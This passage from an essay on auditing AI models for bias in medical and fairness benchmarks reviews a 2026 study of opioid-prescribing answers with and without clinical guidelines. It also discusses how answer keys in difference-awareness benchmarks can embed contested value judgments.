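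### Do guidelines steady the answers?

If a model's answers depend on incidental wording, giving it a relevant clinical guideline might help. Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026) tested this in *Beyond Binary Audits*, using ten Q-Pain cases of patients recovering from surgery, including the man with the head wound. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two genders. In the original Q-Pain tests, GPT-3 was slightly more likely to refuse opioids to Black women (26.6 percent) than to white men (24.8 percent). The four newer models that Roy and colleagues tested agreed to prescribe in nearly every case, so a yes-or-no question no longer revealed any difference.

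The amount was much less stable. The original question offered one or four weeks' supply, and a clinical expert had marked one week as correct in all ten cases. Roy and colleagues added two options, "two weeks" and "none of the above", but changed nothing about the patients. In half the tests, the software searched 77 guidelines on pain and surgery and put the ten most relevant passages into the prompt. The search did not use the patient's name or group. The table shows how often each model chose one week.

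| Model | No guidelines, two options | No guidelines, four options | Guidelines, two options | Guidelines, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 68% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 59% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0% | 88% | 63% |

Adding the options lowered accuracy by 21 points on average without guidelines and by 14 points with them. With four options, every model did better with guidelines than without. But even with guidelines, adding the options lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about 40 points and Llama's by about 25. When the researchers reversed the order of the same guideline passages, GPT-5.4 agreed to prescribe in only 86 percent of cases.

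The improvement may not mean that the models judged individual patients better. One week was always the correct answer, so a model that gave everybody the smallest supply would have scored 100 percent. Guidelines on opioids often advise caution, and they may only have led the models to choose smaller amounts. A better test would include patients who need more than a week's supply.

Differences between groups were mostly small. With the extra options, GPT-4.1 mini moved to a larger supply for 40 percent of white patients and 30 percent of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, but with only 20 versions per race, the gap could easily be chance. The researchers then added combinations of mental illness, opioid tolerance and earlier pain, which produced 1,600 prompts per condition. Only Llama without guidelines showed a significant difference between groups, and the difference disappeared when the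 model had the guidelines. Roy and colleagues conclude that passing a fairness test does not show that a model is stable.

### Do written cases resemble practice?

Most of these tests state the patient's group in a word or two and keep everything else the same. This avoids most of the philosophical objections to changing a person's race, but real records differ in more than the label. The 2026 pain audit cites a study of emergency triage in which stigmatising language made models recommend less aggressive care, and stronger language had a larger effect. If doctors write about Black patients this way more often, a model could treat them worse without using their race, and swapping the word "Black" for "white" would not reveal it.

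Another study it cites judged triage decisions by what later happened to the patients. Labels for homelessness, psychiatric history, age, substance use and frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, while labels for race, language and insurance did not. An audit that swaps only race and sex could miss the most harmful labels.

Exam questions often mention a patient's race or sex as a clue to the diagnosis, so a model may reasonably treat an added race or sex label as a hint. It might ignore the same detail in an ordinary hospital record.

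### Who decides that a difference is warranted?

Measuring difference awareness requires someone to write an answer key. Factual keys are the easiest to defend. People can agree, for example, that the law allows a synagogue to prefer Jewish candidates, whether or not they approve of it. For the legal benchmark, one of Wang's co-authors with legal training collected 66 scenarios from American case law as it stood at the end of 2024, then reworded each about 15 times.

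The value-based answer keys are more contentious. In the affirmative action benchmark, the correct answer is to make an effort to recruit more Black university teachers but not more Black sewing machine operators, because Black Americans are underrepresented only in the first job. Someone who thinks institutions should never favour a racial group would choose equal treatment both times and score zero for difference awareness, even if they knew the employment figures.

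Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject these values, and they advise users to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose and not to average them. But the affirmative action questions ask only whether there "should" be an effort, without stating the value behind the answer key. The score therefore depends both on whether a model can recognise a difference and on whether it agrees with a policy. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues use doesn't solve this, because Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged but does not specify race as the way to identify them.

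Stating the value in the question would help. For example, a question could say that a university wants to recruit from groups that are underrepresented among its teachers, then ask which group qualifies. Supporters and opponents of the policy should give the same answer, so a wrong answer would show a mistake rather than a disagreement about values. This kind of test could not determine which value a model should follow when nobody has stated one.

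A medical version could include cases where race should not change the answer, like the head wound, and cases where sex should change it, like the creatinine result. Doctors would have to give a reason and source for each label, and revise the labels when the evidence changed, as it did for the race multiplier in the kidney equation.
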